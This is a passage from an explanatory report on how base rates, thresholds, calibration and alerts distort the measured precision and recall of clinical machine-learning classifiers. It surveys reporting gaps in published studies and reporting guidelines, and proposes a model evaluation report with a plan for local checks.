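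Random assignment should have given the two groups the same base rate, but known cancers number 7.9 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the standard group. Chance may explain part of this difference, but better detection probably does too. Some of the extra cancers found with AI might otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than two years. Similar cancers in the standard group would be missing from its count, making its recall look too high. If that group really had 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, its recall would be 63%.

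Mechanically applying the odds formula here would attribute most of the improvement in precision to a higher base rate. That would be misleading, because the screening method itself affected how many cancers the researchers counted.

### When nobody checks the unflagged patients

Precision is usually the easiest figure for a hospital to monitor, because clinicians examine the flagged patients anyway. Recall also requires knowing how many sick patients the classifier missed. The Swedish researchers could report precision in February 2025, but could not report recall until 2026, after two years of follow-up on the last women.

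A hospital could instead check a random sample of unflagged patients, but the sample must be large when the condition is rare. In the running example at a base rate of 5%, only 5 of 860 unflagged patients are sick. More than half the time, a sample of 100 would include no sick patients, and finding ten would require checking about 1,700 unflagged patients.

The sepsis studies have a related problem. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated count as not having sepsis. Measured recall is too high if the model also missed these patients, and measured precision is too low if it flagged them, because those correct warnings count as false alarms.

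Inputs that reflect what clinicians already know can also inflate a model's measured performance. The first Epic version used antibiotic orders as an input. In an earlier study that Dutta and colleagues cite, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop for the second version when they counted only predictions made before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

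### When an alert changes the outcome

A successful alert may prevent the event it predicts, making a correct prediction look like a false alarm. In the running example at a base rate of 5%, suppose that clinicians treat the flagged patients and prevent the predicted event in 20 of the 45 who would have had it:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 3% |
| Recall | 90% | 83% |
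| Specificity | 90% | 88% |
| Precision | 32% | 18% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The classifier made the same predictions in both columns. A hospital could easily mistake the change for a base-rate shift, since a drop in the base rate to 3% would by itself reduce precision to 22%. The hospital might then retrain or abandon a classifier that was helping patients.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured recall was about 40% below its true value and measured precision about 65% below. Negative predictive value was unaffected because they assumed the model influences care only through its alerts.

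They propose correcting the measured precision for the events that treatment prevented:

true precision = measured precision + (share of all patients whose event the alerts prevented) / flag rate.

In the example this is 0.18 + (0.02 / 0.14), or 32%. A hospital can't observe the prevented events, so Ansari and colleagues estimate them from the effect of the treatment and the share of patients who received it before and after the model's introduction. This requires accounting for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, and a hospital can't confirm from data that it has done so. Their method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it would not work for a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes. The evidence for it so far comes from simulations.

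Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a more direct answer, but it becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on them.

Sepsis alerts can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that the share of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the hospitals introduced the new version. The hospitals had already used alerts from the old version, so the new one was less likely to change how clinicians behaved.

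Running a model silently, as the Massachusetts hospitals did, avoids both effects. At 60% recall, the model's precision in Massachusetts was 20%, within the 13% to 26% range at the four systems with live alerts. The hospitals differed in too many other ways for this comparison to rule out bias from the alerts.

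## Surveys of published papers: what clinical studies report

To estimate a classifier's precision at another hospital, a reader needs its recall and specificity at a stated threshold, the number of patients behind each figure, and the new hospital's base rate. To check the published precision, the reader also needs the test set's base rate. Many papers omit at least one of the figures they could report. Most surveys of these omissions cover one disease or one type of data, so they don't provide an overall rate for clinical research.

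### Metrics in studies of rare events

Gebeyehu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, reviewed 117 studies. They searched PubMed and Web of Science up to September 2024 and excluded studies of images, sound and wearable sensors. In the median study, the rarer class made up 7.9% of cases.

Thirty-one studies reported only one metric, and in 25 of them it was the AUROC. Readers can't calculate recall, specificity or precision from an AUROC alone, so they can't tell from those 25 papers how many false alarms to expect. Three others reported only recall, which a classifier can raise to 100% by flagging everyone. Studies with a medical focus reported a median of four metrics, compared with two for studies that focused on methods. Only three or four of the 117 studies (the review's abstract and results give different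 numbers) accounted for the consequences of false positives and false negatives when evaluating performance.

In 26 studies, researchers created the imbalance by removing cases from one class. In 25 studies, they resampled the data to make the classes more equal. Seven of these compared results before and after resampling. Overall, resampling improved detection of positive cases and worsened detection of negative ones, as in Demortier's tests on flight delays.

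How often studies report the AUROC differs between fields. All ten studies in *The Machine Learning Models in Major Cardiovascular Adverse Events Prediction* (2025), a review of programs that use heart CT scans, reported it. In *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* (2026), 65% of the studies did not report it. The mean F1-score in that review was 0.90, which is hard to interpret without the base rates. A program that called everyone positive would have an F1-score of 0.67 if half the patients were sick and 0.89 if 80% were.

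An earlier review of class imbalance and the choice of metrics in healthcare is hard to rely on. PLOS Digital Health's *Expression of Concern* (2025) reports that the review included two retracted papers, one of them retracted before the review came out, and that the references in one table do not match their descriptions.

### Thresholds, calibration and sample sizes

Godau and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published between January 2020 and early March 2023 that used any of the public image collections in their experiments. Only one explicitly mentioned recalibration. About three quarters did not state how they turned scores into decisions, and Godau and colleagues assume that these papers chose the class with the highest score.

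The threshold matters because precision can change greatly with it, as it did for the University of York's classifier in RARE25. However, researchers who use public image collections often want to compare algorithms rather than prepare one for use in a hospital. Papers about products close to clinical use may describe their thresholds more often.

Other reviews also found little on calibration. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Models for the Detection and Prediction of Sarcopenia* (2026) covers 28 studies of age-related muscle loss, 10 of which assessed calibration. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) covers 28 studies of cancer patients, of which four reported calibration methods such as model updating and seven reported on class imbalance. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026)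 covers 30 studies of esophageal cancer. Twenty-nine described how they built and internally validated their models, but only five addressed class imbalance. More papers may give the base rate, since a paper can report the number of patients in each class without discussing imbalance.

*Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) scored 53 studies against TRIPOD, a reporting checklist for prediction models, or its newer version for AI. The 31 studies with conventional statistical models met 38% of the items on average, and the 22 machine-learning studies met 28%. Part of that gap may come from scoring the two groups with different checklists.

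Public information about commercial products is also limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 323 of the public summaries gave a sample size. Of the 368 that named a type of study, 63 described a case-control study, whose base rate is artificial. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorized in 2024, and fewer than one in five had public summaries with complete figures for sensitivity and specificity. A hospital that relied on the other summaries could not project precision.

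### One quantity under two names

*Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction* (Ehtemam, Sadeghi Esfahlani and colleagues, 2024) searched four databases and included 41 studies from 2011 to 2022. It excluded studies of social media, military personnel, images and free text. Of the 41 studies, 32 reported the AUROC, 15 reported sensitivity and specificity, and 13 reported accuracy.

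Positive predictive value and precision are the same quantity, but the review lists them separately. Six studies reported positive predictive value, ranging from 0.01 to 0.62 with a pooled average of 0.10. Three others reported precision, with a pooled average of 0.91, so nine studies reported this quantity in total. Only four reported negative predictive value.

The gap between 0.10 and 0.91 probably comes from how the studies calculated precision and has little to do with the quality of the classifiers. In two of the three studies that reported "precision", recall is identical to accuracy for both outcomes they predicted. In one of them, recall and accuracy are both 98.6% for suicide attempts. Accuracy is an average of the two classes' recalls, weighted by class size, so these two studies probably reported averages over both classes instead of results for the people at risk. Such averages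 can be high even for a useless program. If 1.4% of people had attempted suicide, a program that called everyone negative would have an average recall of 98.6% and an average precision of 97.2% (counting its precision for the positive class as zero).

*A modular deep learning architecture for interpretable disease prediction* (Rathod, Amrutkar and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of six earlier studies that shows the same pattern. Five entries give a number for accuracy, but only one gives a number for precision. That study, on diabetes, has a recall and an accuracy of 90.70%.

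Base rates explain much of the range among the six studies that reported positive predictive value (precision). Precision was 0.7% in a South Korean study of 48,047 people and about 61% in a Canadian study of 1,623, even though the Korean classifier had the higher likelihood ratio (3.6 compared with about 2). The studies' figures imply a base rate of about 0.2% in the Korean study and at least a third in the Canadian one. The review's pooled precision of 0.10 doesn't describe either population. Its other averages also call for caution, because the interval for pooled recall runs from 0.15 to 1.29 and recall can't exceed 1.

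### Papers that project to other base rates

Some recent papers do the projection for their readers. In *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers*, Erdoğdu, Gül and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, from similar conditions using ordinary blood tests. All 422 patients had been referred to one hospital's hematology department, and 48.1% had myeloma. The researchers chose the threshold on training data and fixed it before testing the program on 127 other patients. They also reported calibration and the number of test patients in each class.

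Precision was 93.1% in the test. Assuming the same recall and specificity, the paper projects a precision of 78.4% at a base rate of 20%, 61.8% at 10%, 43.4% at 5% and 12.7% at 1%. It describes 5% as typical of a general hematology clinic, so more than half of the positive calls there would be wrong.

These projections are given without a margin of error, which would be wide. Specificity was estimated from 66 patients, 62 of whom were classified correctly, so its 95% interval runs from about 85% to 98%. With that uncertainty alone, precision at a base rate of 5% could be anywhere from 24% to 66%.

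Specificity could also change outside the referral clinic. Most of the patients without myeloma were anemic, even more so than those with it, so the models learned to associate higher hemoglobin with myeloma. In general practice, most people without myeloma have normal hemoglobin, which could raise their scores. Erdoğdu and colleagues say the models would need recalibration and separate validation for use in such settings.

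Their lowest base rate is also too high for its label, "general population". The paper gives a rate of six or seven new cases per 100,000 people a year, so even ten years' worth of undiagnosed cases would mean a base rate below 0.1% and therefore precision below 2%.

Agha, Yasin and AlShamsi (2025), in *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, also questioned their own recall and specificity. They compared 53 intensive-care patients with sepsis to 104 outpatients with no sign of infection, and reported a precision of 87.0%. They projected that precision would be 35.2% in an emergency department with a base rate of 5%.

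They then argued that this was still too high, because telling critically ill patients from stable outpatients is much easier than recognizing sepsis in an emergency department. Using published estimates of how much such designs inflate results, they lowered recall from 88.5% to 58–74% and specificity from 91.3% to 66–81%, which reduced projected precision to 9–15%. The size of this second correction is uncertain because it comes from other studies, not from emergency patients who took the same blood test.

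Their explanation of the model's poor calibration is less convincing. They attribute it to the difference in base rate between their sample and emergency departments, but they measured calibration on that sample, where the difference has no effect. They also report a calibration slope of −0.06, which would mean that sepsis was slightly less common among patients with higher predicted risk. That is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.94 and suggests an error in how they calculated or tested the probabilities.

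McFadden, Inglis and Reynolds (2026), in *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes*, present software that also projects how a classifier's performance would change with the base rate. Blood cultures test for bacteria in the blood, and typically 5% to 15% of them are positive. The program measures recall and specificity on patients held back from training, then recalculates precision, negative predictive value and F1-score for base rates across that range. It does this at two thresholds, a default of 0.3 and the one with the highest sum of recall and specificity. It also plots balanced accuracy and both error rates, which are always flat lines because they don't depend on the base rate.

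The paper describes the software and gives no results, but the approach has an advantage over the myeloma projection. Its range covers the variation between hospitals that order the same test, so recall and specificity are more likely to carry over than they are from a referral clinic to the general population. The probabilities need more caution because, by default, the software gives the rarer class extra weight in training and does not recalibrate, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% risk.

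A small test set can make precision look too good when it is projected to a different base rate. Rathod and colleagues, whose method includes calculating precision at realistic base rates, report perfect specificity for one model on a set of 195 voice recordings used to detect Parkinson's disease. That specificity would imply 100% precision at any base rate. But even if all 195 recordings had come from healthy people, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1.5%. At a base rate of 1%, precision could then be as low as 40%, even with perfect recall.

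*Advancing Gastrointestinal Cancer Risk Prediction With Patient-Centered Machine Learning* (2026) tested its models at a very low disease incidence. Their precision was at most 5%, compared with 2% for a model that ignored the patients' data. This suggests a base rate of about 2%, so the negative predictive value of up to 99% is only about one percentage point higher than the 98% from calling every patient negative.

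### Checking whether a paper's figures fit together

A reader can often detect an undisclosed or misplaced base rate by running the odds formula backwards:

base rate / (1 − base rate) = precision / (1 − precision) × (1 − *s*) / *r*.

If the result differs clearly from the base rate in the paper, the precision probably describes a different set of patients.

In *A machine learning model identifies patients in need of autoimmune disease testing*, Forrest, Petrazzini and colleagues (2023) used health records to predict who had received an autoantibody blood test, which doctors order when they suspect certain autoimmune diseases. For external validation, they used a database of 136,522 people, of whom 19,264 (14%) had received the blood test. Recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value were all 0.82.

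Those figures can't all describe a group with a base rate of 14%. The formula gives (0.82 / 0.18) × (0.18 / 0.82) = 1, which means a base rate of 50%. This is because, according to the paper's methods section, the researchers used everyone who had received the blood test and an equal number of randomly chosen people who had not in each of 100 repetitions.

With the same recall and specificity, the model would flag about 36,900 people in the whole database. About 15,800 of them would have received the blood test, so precision would be 43%. Negative predictive value would be 97%. Forrest and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the balanced design may limit precision where few people have had the test. But their results table lists the 14% and the precision of 0.82 in the same row, so a reader who saw only the table would expect far fewer false positives.

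Here is the same check for several of the studies. "Amyloidosis" refers to *INSIGHT Model* (2026), which searches heart failure patients' records for a disease in which protein deposits damage the heart.

| | Stated base rate | Recall / specificity | Printed precision / NPV | Expected precision / NPV | Base rate that fits the printed precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myeloma | 48% | 88.5% / 93.9% | 93.1% / 89.9% | 93.1% / 89.9% | 48% |
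| Sepsis | 34% | 88.5% / 91.3% | 87.0% / 92.2% | 84% / 94% | 40% |
| Autoimmune testing, internal | 23% | 90% / 87% | 88% / 90% | 67% / 97% | 51% |
| Autoimmune testing, external | 14% | 82% / 82% | 82% / 82% | 43% / 97% | 50% |
| Amyloidosis | 1.1% | 77.5% / 94.7% | 19.9% / 99.6% | 14% / 99.7% | 1.7% |

The sepsis study's precision and negative predictive value both fit a base rate of about 40%, not the 34% in the sample, and the paper does not explain the difference. This changes precision by only three percentage points, much less than in the autoimmune study.

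The amyloidosis study also reports a flag rate, which allows a second check of the base rate. The share of all patients who are true positives equals both precision × flag rate and recall × base rate. With the study's precision of 19.9%, flag rate of 6.5% and recall of 77.5%, the base rate is 0.199 × 0.065 / 0.775, or 1.7%, which matches the result from the odds formula. The reported percentages are therefore consistent with each other, but not with the reported 1,108 cases among 100,290 patients, a base rate of 1.1%. The researchers may have calculated the percentages on a test set with a larger share of cases, which would explain the difference.

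If a paper gives the size of each class, the percentages should also correspond to whole numbers of patients. The myeloma results do. All four printed percentages follow if the classifier correctly identified 54 of the 61 patients with myeloma and 62 of the 66 without it. That means it missed seven patients with myeloma, but a separate breakdown by blood protein level in the same paper shows only six missed. The breakdown may have used a different threshold.

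A mismatch can occur without a mistake if the researchers averaged each metric over many test runs, because averages need not satisfy the formula exactly. Results that match may still not hold elsewhere, because a test on patients who are unusually easy to classify can also produce consistent figures.

Rounding also weakens the check when specificity is high. A specificity printed as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%. With a recall of 90% and a base rate of 1%, that range allows any precision between 38% and 65%, and readers would need the four counts to find the correct value.

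## Good practice: what a report should contain

Several groups have issued guidance that would fill some of the gaps in published papers. Some of it sets out what authors should report, some helps readers judge a finished study, and some helps researchers choose metrics.

### What current guidance covers

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current checklist for papers that develop or evaluate a clinical prediction model. Its 27 items cover base rates within a study thoroughly. Authors should report how many participants had the outcome and how many did not, and the number of outcome events in each analysis, so readers can calculate the base rate in the training, tuning and test data. Authors who evaluate a model should also compare how common the outcome was in their data and in the development data. The abstract should also state the number of participants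 and events.

The checklist is weaker on how the model will be used. Authors describe the target population but don't have to estimate how common the condition is there. Developers have to explain how they chose any threshold, but that item does not apply to studies that only evaluate a model. A hospital testing a sepsis model it has bought could therefore complete every applicable item without explaining the threshold it used. Authors must list their measures and give confidence intervals, but they choose which measures to report, so a paper with an AUROC and a calibration plot but no recall or specificity could comply.

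No item covers cases that the classifier defers to clinicians. The closest items cover missing data and poor-quality inputs. A classifier can defer a case because its prediction is uncertain even when the inputs are complete and of good quality, so readers could not tell from those items how many sick patients it deferred.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging whether researchers developed a model well and whether its published performance is likely to be biased. One is whether the evaluation used data without any correction for class imbalance. An assessor would probably have to answer "no" for the autoimmune-testing study, because its data were artificially balanced. That answer would not automatically mean a high risk of bias, because assessors make the final judgment for each part of the study.

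*Metrics reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for choosing metrics for medical image analysis. A consortium of 73 experts developed the procedure through workshops and repeated surveys. Users first answer questions about their task, including whether the class proportions in the test set match those in the target population.

| | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI | *Metrics reloaded* |
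|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Numbers with and without the outcome | Are the participants representative? | Do class shares match the target population? |
| Threshold | How developers chose it | No question | Affects which metrics to use |
| Per-class results | Authors choose the measures | No question | Optional, beside an overall score |
| Calibration | Given as an example of a measure | Given as an example of a measure | Included if the user requests it |
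| Recalibration after balancing the training data | Authors describe any method used | Did the developers do it? | Not a separate step |
| Uncertainty | Confidence intervals | Is the sample size reasonable? | Confidence intervals |
| Deferred cases | No item | No question | No step |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that compare a test's results with a reference standard. It is the natural starting point for reporting on a classifier that gives only a yes-or-no answer.

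CLAIM is a checklist for AI in medical imaging. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide to research on images of the jaws and face, summarizes it as encouraging detail on what the dataset contains, how it was annotated and divided, and how performance was evaluated. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology*, a review that scored papers against the 2024 revision, lists separate items for how researchers selected subsets of the data and the level at which they separated training and test data. The second item matters for studies that count slices instead of patients, because test results will probably look too good if slices from one patient appear in both sets.

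The FDA's draft guidance on devices that contain AI is more specific about results than TRIPOD+AI, since it names per-class metrics and the four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives).

### Net benefit

Moons and colleagues give net benefit, calibration and discrimination as examples of what an evaluation should measure. Net benefit combines correct detections and false alarms in one number, using a stated judgment of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

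In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues evaluate ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use that risk to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had malignant tumors and 460 had benign ones. At the commonly recommended risk threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with malignant tumors and 164 of those with benign tumors.

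The threshold implies an exchange rate between the two errors. Surgeons who choose advanced surgery whenever the risk is at least 10% accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Each false positive therefore counts as a ninth of a true positive. With *n* for the number of patients and *t* for the threshold,

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

= 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.44.

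To interpret that number, readers need to compare it with what surgeons could achieve without the model. If surgeons performed advanced surgery on nobody, the net benefit would be 0. If they performed it on everybody, it would be 434/894 − (460/894) × (1/9), or 0.43. The model's advantage over operating on everybody is therefore only 0.014. It spares 296 women with benign tumors an advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If nine avoided operations are worth one detected cancer, sparing those women is worth about 33 detected cancers, so the net gain is equivalent to detecting 13 more cancers among the 894 women.

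People can reasonably disagree about how many unnecessary operations to accept for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for this decision ranging from 5% to 40%, which correspond to accepting 19 and 1.5 unnecessary operations respectively. A decision curve plots net benefit across such a range, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple policies throughout.

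Net benefit depends on the base rate and can't exceed it. A value of 0.44 is close to the maximum of 0.49 in this test, but would be impossible in a clinic where 5% of patients had cancer.

It is also closely related to expected cost, the measure that Godau and colleagues prefer. If one missed case is as bad as *C* false alarms, then

expected cost = *C* × (base rate − net benefit).

At the same threshold and base rate, net benefit and expected cost therefore always rank classifiers in the same order. However, researchers can choose the threshold differently for each measure. The exchange rate determines the threshold for net benefit, while Van Calster and colleagues describe expected cost as using whichever threshold gives the lowest cost. For ADNEX, that threshold was 6%, with an expected cost of 0.35, compared with 0.38 at the 10% threshold using the formula above.

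The difference probably reflects poor calibration. The test included 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted, so a woman with a stated risk of 6% was often at higher risk. A hospital that used the recommended threshold without recalibrating would incur the higher cost. Godau and colleagues reduce this problem by recalibrating the probabilities first.

### The dispute over which metrics to report

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures and recommend a core set: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition. They allow recall, specificity, and the positive and negative predictive values only as descriptive additions. But they consider the predictive values more relevant to clinicians than recall and specificity, because a clinician sees the model's prediction before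 knowing the diagnosis.

They reject accuracy and the F1-score because neither is "proper" at most clinical thresholds. A proper measure gives its best expected score when a model's probabilities are correct. For example, when the researchers recalibrated the ADNEX model, its probabilities became more accurate and recall rose, but accuracy, F1 and the MCC all fell considerably. The original model had underestimated risk, so recalibration moved more women above the 10% threshold, including some with benign tumors. Accuracy gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed cancer, although a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad. A developer who used accuracy to choose between the two versions would have kept the one with worse probabilities.

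Another problem with the F1-score is that it ignores true negatives, so its value depends on which class researchers treat as positive. In the running example at a base rate of 5%, it is 0.47 when sick patients are the positive class and 0.94 when healthy patients are. Reporting precision and recall for both classes avoids this ambiguity.

Maier-Hein and colleagues allow a wider choice of metrics. They recommend expected cost if some errors are worse than others. Otherwise, they consider accuracy, balanced accuracy or the MCC, depending largely on the base rates in the test set and the target population. They also recommend looking at each class separately, since a classifier can have a good overall score but perform poorly on one class.

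The two groups disagree partly because they cover different tasks. *Metrics reloaded* also covers programs that find or outline objects in an image. If a program searches a scan for lesions, nobody can count the places where it correctly found nothing, so specificity and net benefit in their usual forms don't apply. Van Calster and colleagues make no claims about such tasks. The two groups still disagree about classifying whole patients or images. Both Van Calster and Maier-Hein helped write TRIPOD+AI, which leaves the choice of measures to authors.

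Researchers also disagree about whether to fix recall at a required level and compare precision, as the RARE25 contest did. Jaspers and colleagues defend this score because it reflects the number of false alarms at a clinically relevant level of recall. Van Calster and colleagues reply that a rule such as "at least 90% recall" sounds reasonable but can require very different thresholds in different populations.

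The running example supports their reply. Keeping its recall at 90% means judging a missed case to be as bad as one false alarm when half the patients are sick, but as bad as 19 false alarms when 5% are, even though the disease and its treatment are the same.

A fixed recall target works well in a contest, where every team classifies the same images and the organizers need one ranking. It is less suitable for deciding whether to use the winning classifier. A hospital that adopts such a target should therefore state how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case.

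Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026), in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, come closest to combining these positions. They call for researchers to report net benefit and accuracy at clinically relevant thresholds, using recall and specificity to project both across credible base rates. They say researchers rarely do this. They also want researchers to check calibration both overall and near the thresholds clinicians will use.

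They also describe calibration as more robust and transportable than metrics that depend on the threshold or base rate. By van Amsterdam's analysis, this may be true for a prognostic model, but the reverse is true under label shift.

A report should give the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at a stated threshold. Readers can then calculate accuracy, F1, expected cost or net benefit, whichever they prefer, at any base rate, as long as label shift holds. The report needs to give the AUROC, the calibration and the results at other thresholds separately, because readers cannot calculate them from these counts.

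### A model report

Here is how a report on the running example might look. Assume that the developers balanced both the training and the test data, and that they intend the classifier for a clinic where about 5% of patients have the condition. The first part contains facts about the study and the intended patients:

| Line | Entry | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in training | 50%, balanced deliberately | Reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% risk |
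| Base rate in testing | 50% (500 of 1,000) | Expecting the test's precision in the clinic |
| Base rate among intended patients | 5%, plausibly 3% to 7%, from clinic records | Projecting to the wrong population |
| Sampling | Confirmed cases and healthy patients collected separately; one result per patient | Overlooking that the test cases may be unusually clear |
| Threshold | Score of 0.5, fixed before the test | Combining results from different thresholds |
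| Counts | 450 true and 50 false positives; 450 true and 50 false negatives | Trusting percentages nobody can check |
| Recall, positive class | 90% (87% to 92%) | Overlooking missed cases when accuracy is high |
| Recall, negative class | 90% (87% to 92%) | Overlooking false alarms when recall is high |
| Acceptance ratio, sick / healthy | 100% / 100% | Ignoring sick patients left to clinicians |

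The second part shows what would happen to 1,000 patients at three base rates. Only the 50% column contains measured results. The ranges are 95% intervals that account for sampling error in recall and specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | 50%, measured | 10%, projected | 5%, projected | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 180 | 140 | Planning for the wrong workload |
| False alarms | 50 | 90 | 95 | Assuming that 90% specificity means few false alarms |
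| Missed cases | 50 | 10 | 5 | Assuming that a negative call rules out disease |
| Precision, positive class | 90% (87–92%) | 50% (43–57%) | 32% (27–38%) | Expecting nine in ten alarms to be correct |
| Precision, negative class | 90% (87–92%) | 98.8% (98.4–99.1%) | 99.4% (99.2–99.6%) | Judging negative calls by the balanced test |
| Actual cases / predicted cases | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.24 | Using uncorrected probabilities |
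| Net benefit of the classifier | 444 | 80 | 34 | Ignoring the relative harm of errors |
| Net benefit of flagging everyone | 444 | 0 | −56 | Crediting the classifier with a benefit available without it |

At a base rate of 5%, the negative class's precision is only 4.4 percentage points higher than it would be if a classifier labelled every patient negative.

The calibration row is based on assumed scores of 0.90 for every positive call and 0.10 for every negative call. At a base rate of 5%, these scores add up to 212 predicted cases per 1,000 patients, more than four times the actual 50. After a correct adjustment for the base rate, the ratio of predicted to actual cases would be 1. A full report would also include a calibration plot, because the average predicted risk can be right even when high predictions are too high and low ones are too low.

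The table gives net benefit in detected cases per 1,000 patients, counting a missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms. On the balanced test set, the classifier does no better than flagging everyone. At a base rate of 5%, it is clearly better than flagging everyone or no one. An enriched test set can therefore make a classifier seem less useful than it would be in practice, even though it inflates precision.

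The 5% column should also give a range for the base rate. If 3% to 7% of patients are sick, precision is between 22% and 40%.

For a classifier that defers, the second table needs a row for deferred patients, divided into sick and healthy. The classifier in the earlier example, which accepted 60% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, would defer 250, 130 and 115 patients per 1,000 at the three base rates, of whom 200, 40 and 20 would be sick. The report should also give the share of all sick patients that the classifier finds, which is 57% in this example, alongside precision and recall on accepted cases.

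If a hospital can change the threshold, a report needs more than one set of counts. Van Calster and colleagues describe a classification plot, which shows measures such as recall and specificity against the threshold. A ROC curve contains much of the same information, but readers can't easily see which threshold produced each point.

### Planning a local check

The report should also tell a hospital how to check the projections and what to do if they are wrong. The easiest check is to compare the flag rate with its projected range, which requires no diagnoses. In the running example, the plausible values of recall, specificity and the base rate give a flag rate between about 10% and 19%. If the classifier flags 30% of patients in its first month, staff should investigate the data feed and the mix of patients before they rely on its predictions. A flag rate within the range is only weak evidence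 that the projections are right, because a lower base rate and a higher false-positive rate can cancel each other out.

The next step is to find out the true diagnosis of the first 100 flagged patients, which would require running the classifier on about 700 patients. If the projected precision of 32% is right, between about 23 and 41 of the 100 will usually have the condition. The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the classifier or recalibrate it, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result.

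Recall takes much longer to estimate. The default rule that Zhong and colleagues give for planning validation studies requires at least ten expected cases, or 200 patients at a base rate of 5%. This minimum keeps their sample-size formulas stable, but ten cases are too few to estimate recall precisely. If the classifier found nine of ten sick patients, the 95% interval would run from about 60% to 98%. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller class. If the classifier found 90 of 100 sick patients, the interval would be about 83% to 94%, but at a 5% base rate the hospital would need to know the true diagnosis of about 2,000 patients. Several hospitals could share that work if their patients and thresholds were similar.

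For classifiers that defer, staff should track the acceptance ratio separately for patients who turn out to be sick and healthy.

The plan should specify who is responsible for these checks and when to repeat them. Cabitza and colleagues argue that monitoring after deployment is essential because practice, laboratory technology and disease prevalence all change. A hospital that changes its threshold or recalibrates the classifier has to start the checks again.

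### Is such a report too long?

Authors could fairly object that they already have too many checklists. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, a scoping review, lists at least 15 guidelines and appraisal tools published from 2016 to 2021, eight of them in 2020. The COVID-19 studies that met only 28% to 38% of TRIPOD items suggest that more guidance does not guarantee better papers. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a tool for scoring how completely papers report what TRIPOD+AI requires. The tool could help journals find omissions, but it also adds another form.

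The model report requires little new research, though. Most of its first table consists of facts the developers already have, and a spreadsheet can calculate almost all of the second. Collins and colleagues allow authors to put details in supplementary material when a journal limits paper length. McFadden and colleagues' blood-culture program automatically produces a report with the number of patients in each class, a table of results and the confusion matrices. Its defaults would still need additions, because it ranks the models by balanced accuracy and doesn't calibrate the probabilities.

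If there is room for only one sentence, as in an abstract, the counts matter most. For the running example, that sentence could be: "At a threshold of 0.5, fixed in advance, the classifier identified 450 of 500 patients with the condition and 450 of 500 without it; at the expected base rate of 5%, we project that 32% of positive calls would be correct." A reader could reconstruct most of the second table from this. The paper would still have to describe the sampling method, because readers cannot calculate from the counts whether the 500 patients with the condition had unusually obvious disease.

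### Could readers mistake projections for measurements?

Readers can mistake a projected precision of 32% in a table for a measured one, and other papers may later cite it without its assumptions. Authors can reduce both risks by labeling every projected column, stating the assumed recall, specificity and base rate beside it, and leaving projections out of the main results table. They can also write "about 95 false alarms per 1,000 patients" instead of giving exact counts for patients nobody has tested.

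If a report leaves out the projection, readers are likely to apply the measured precision of 90% to their own patients. That is also a projection, because it assumes that the base rate will not change. The developers in the running example already know that it will.

A stronger objection is that a projection can be less accurate than the original figure. In the earlier heart-attack example, the true precision was 28%. The projection was 12%, while the specialist clinic's unadjusted figure of 35% was much closer.

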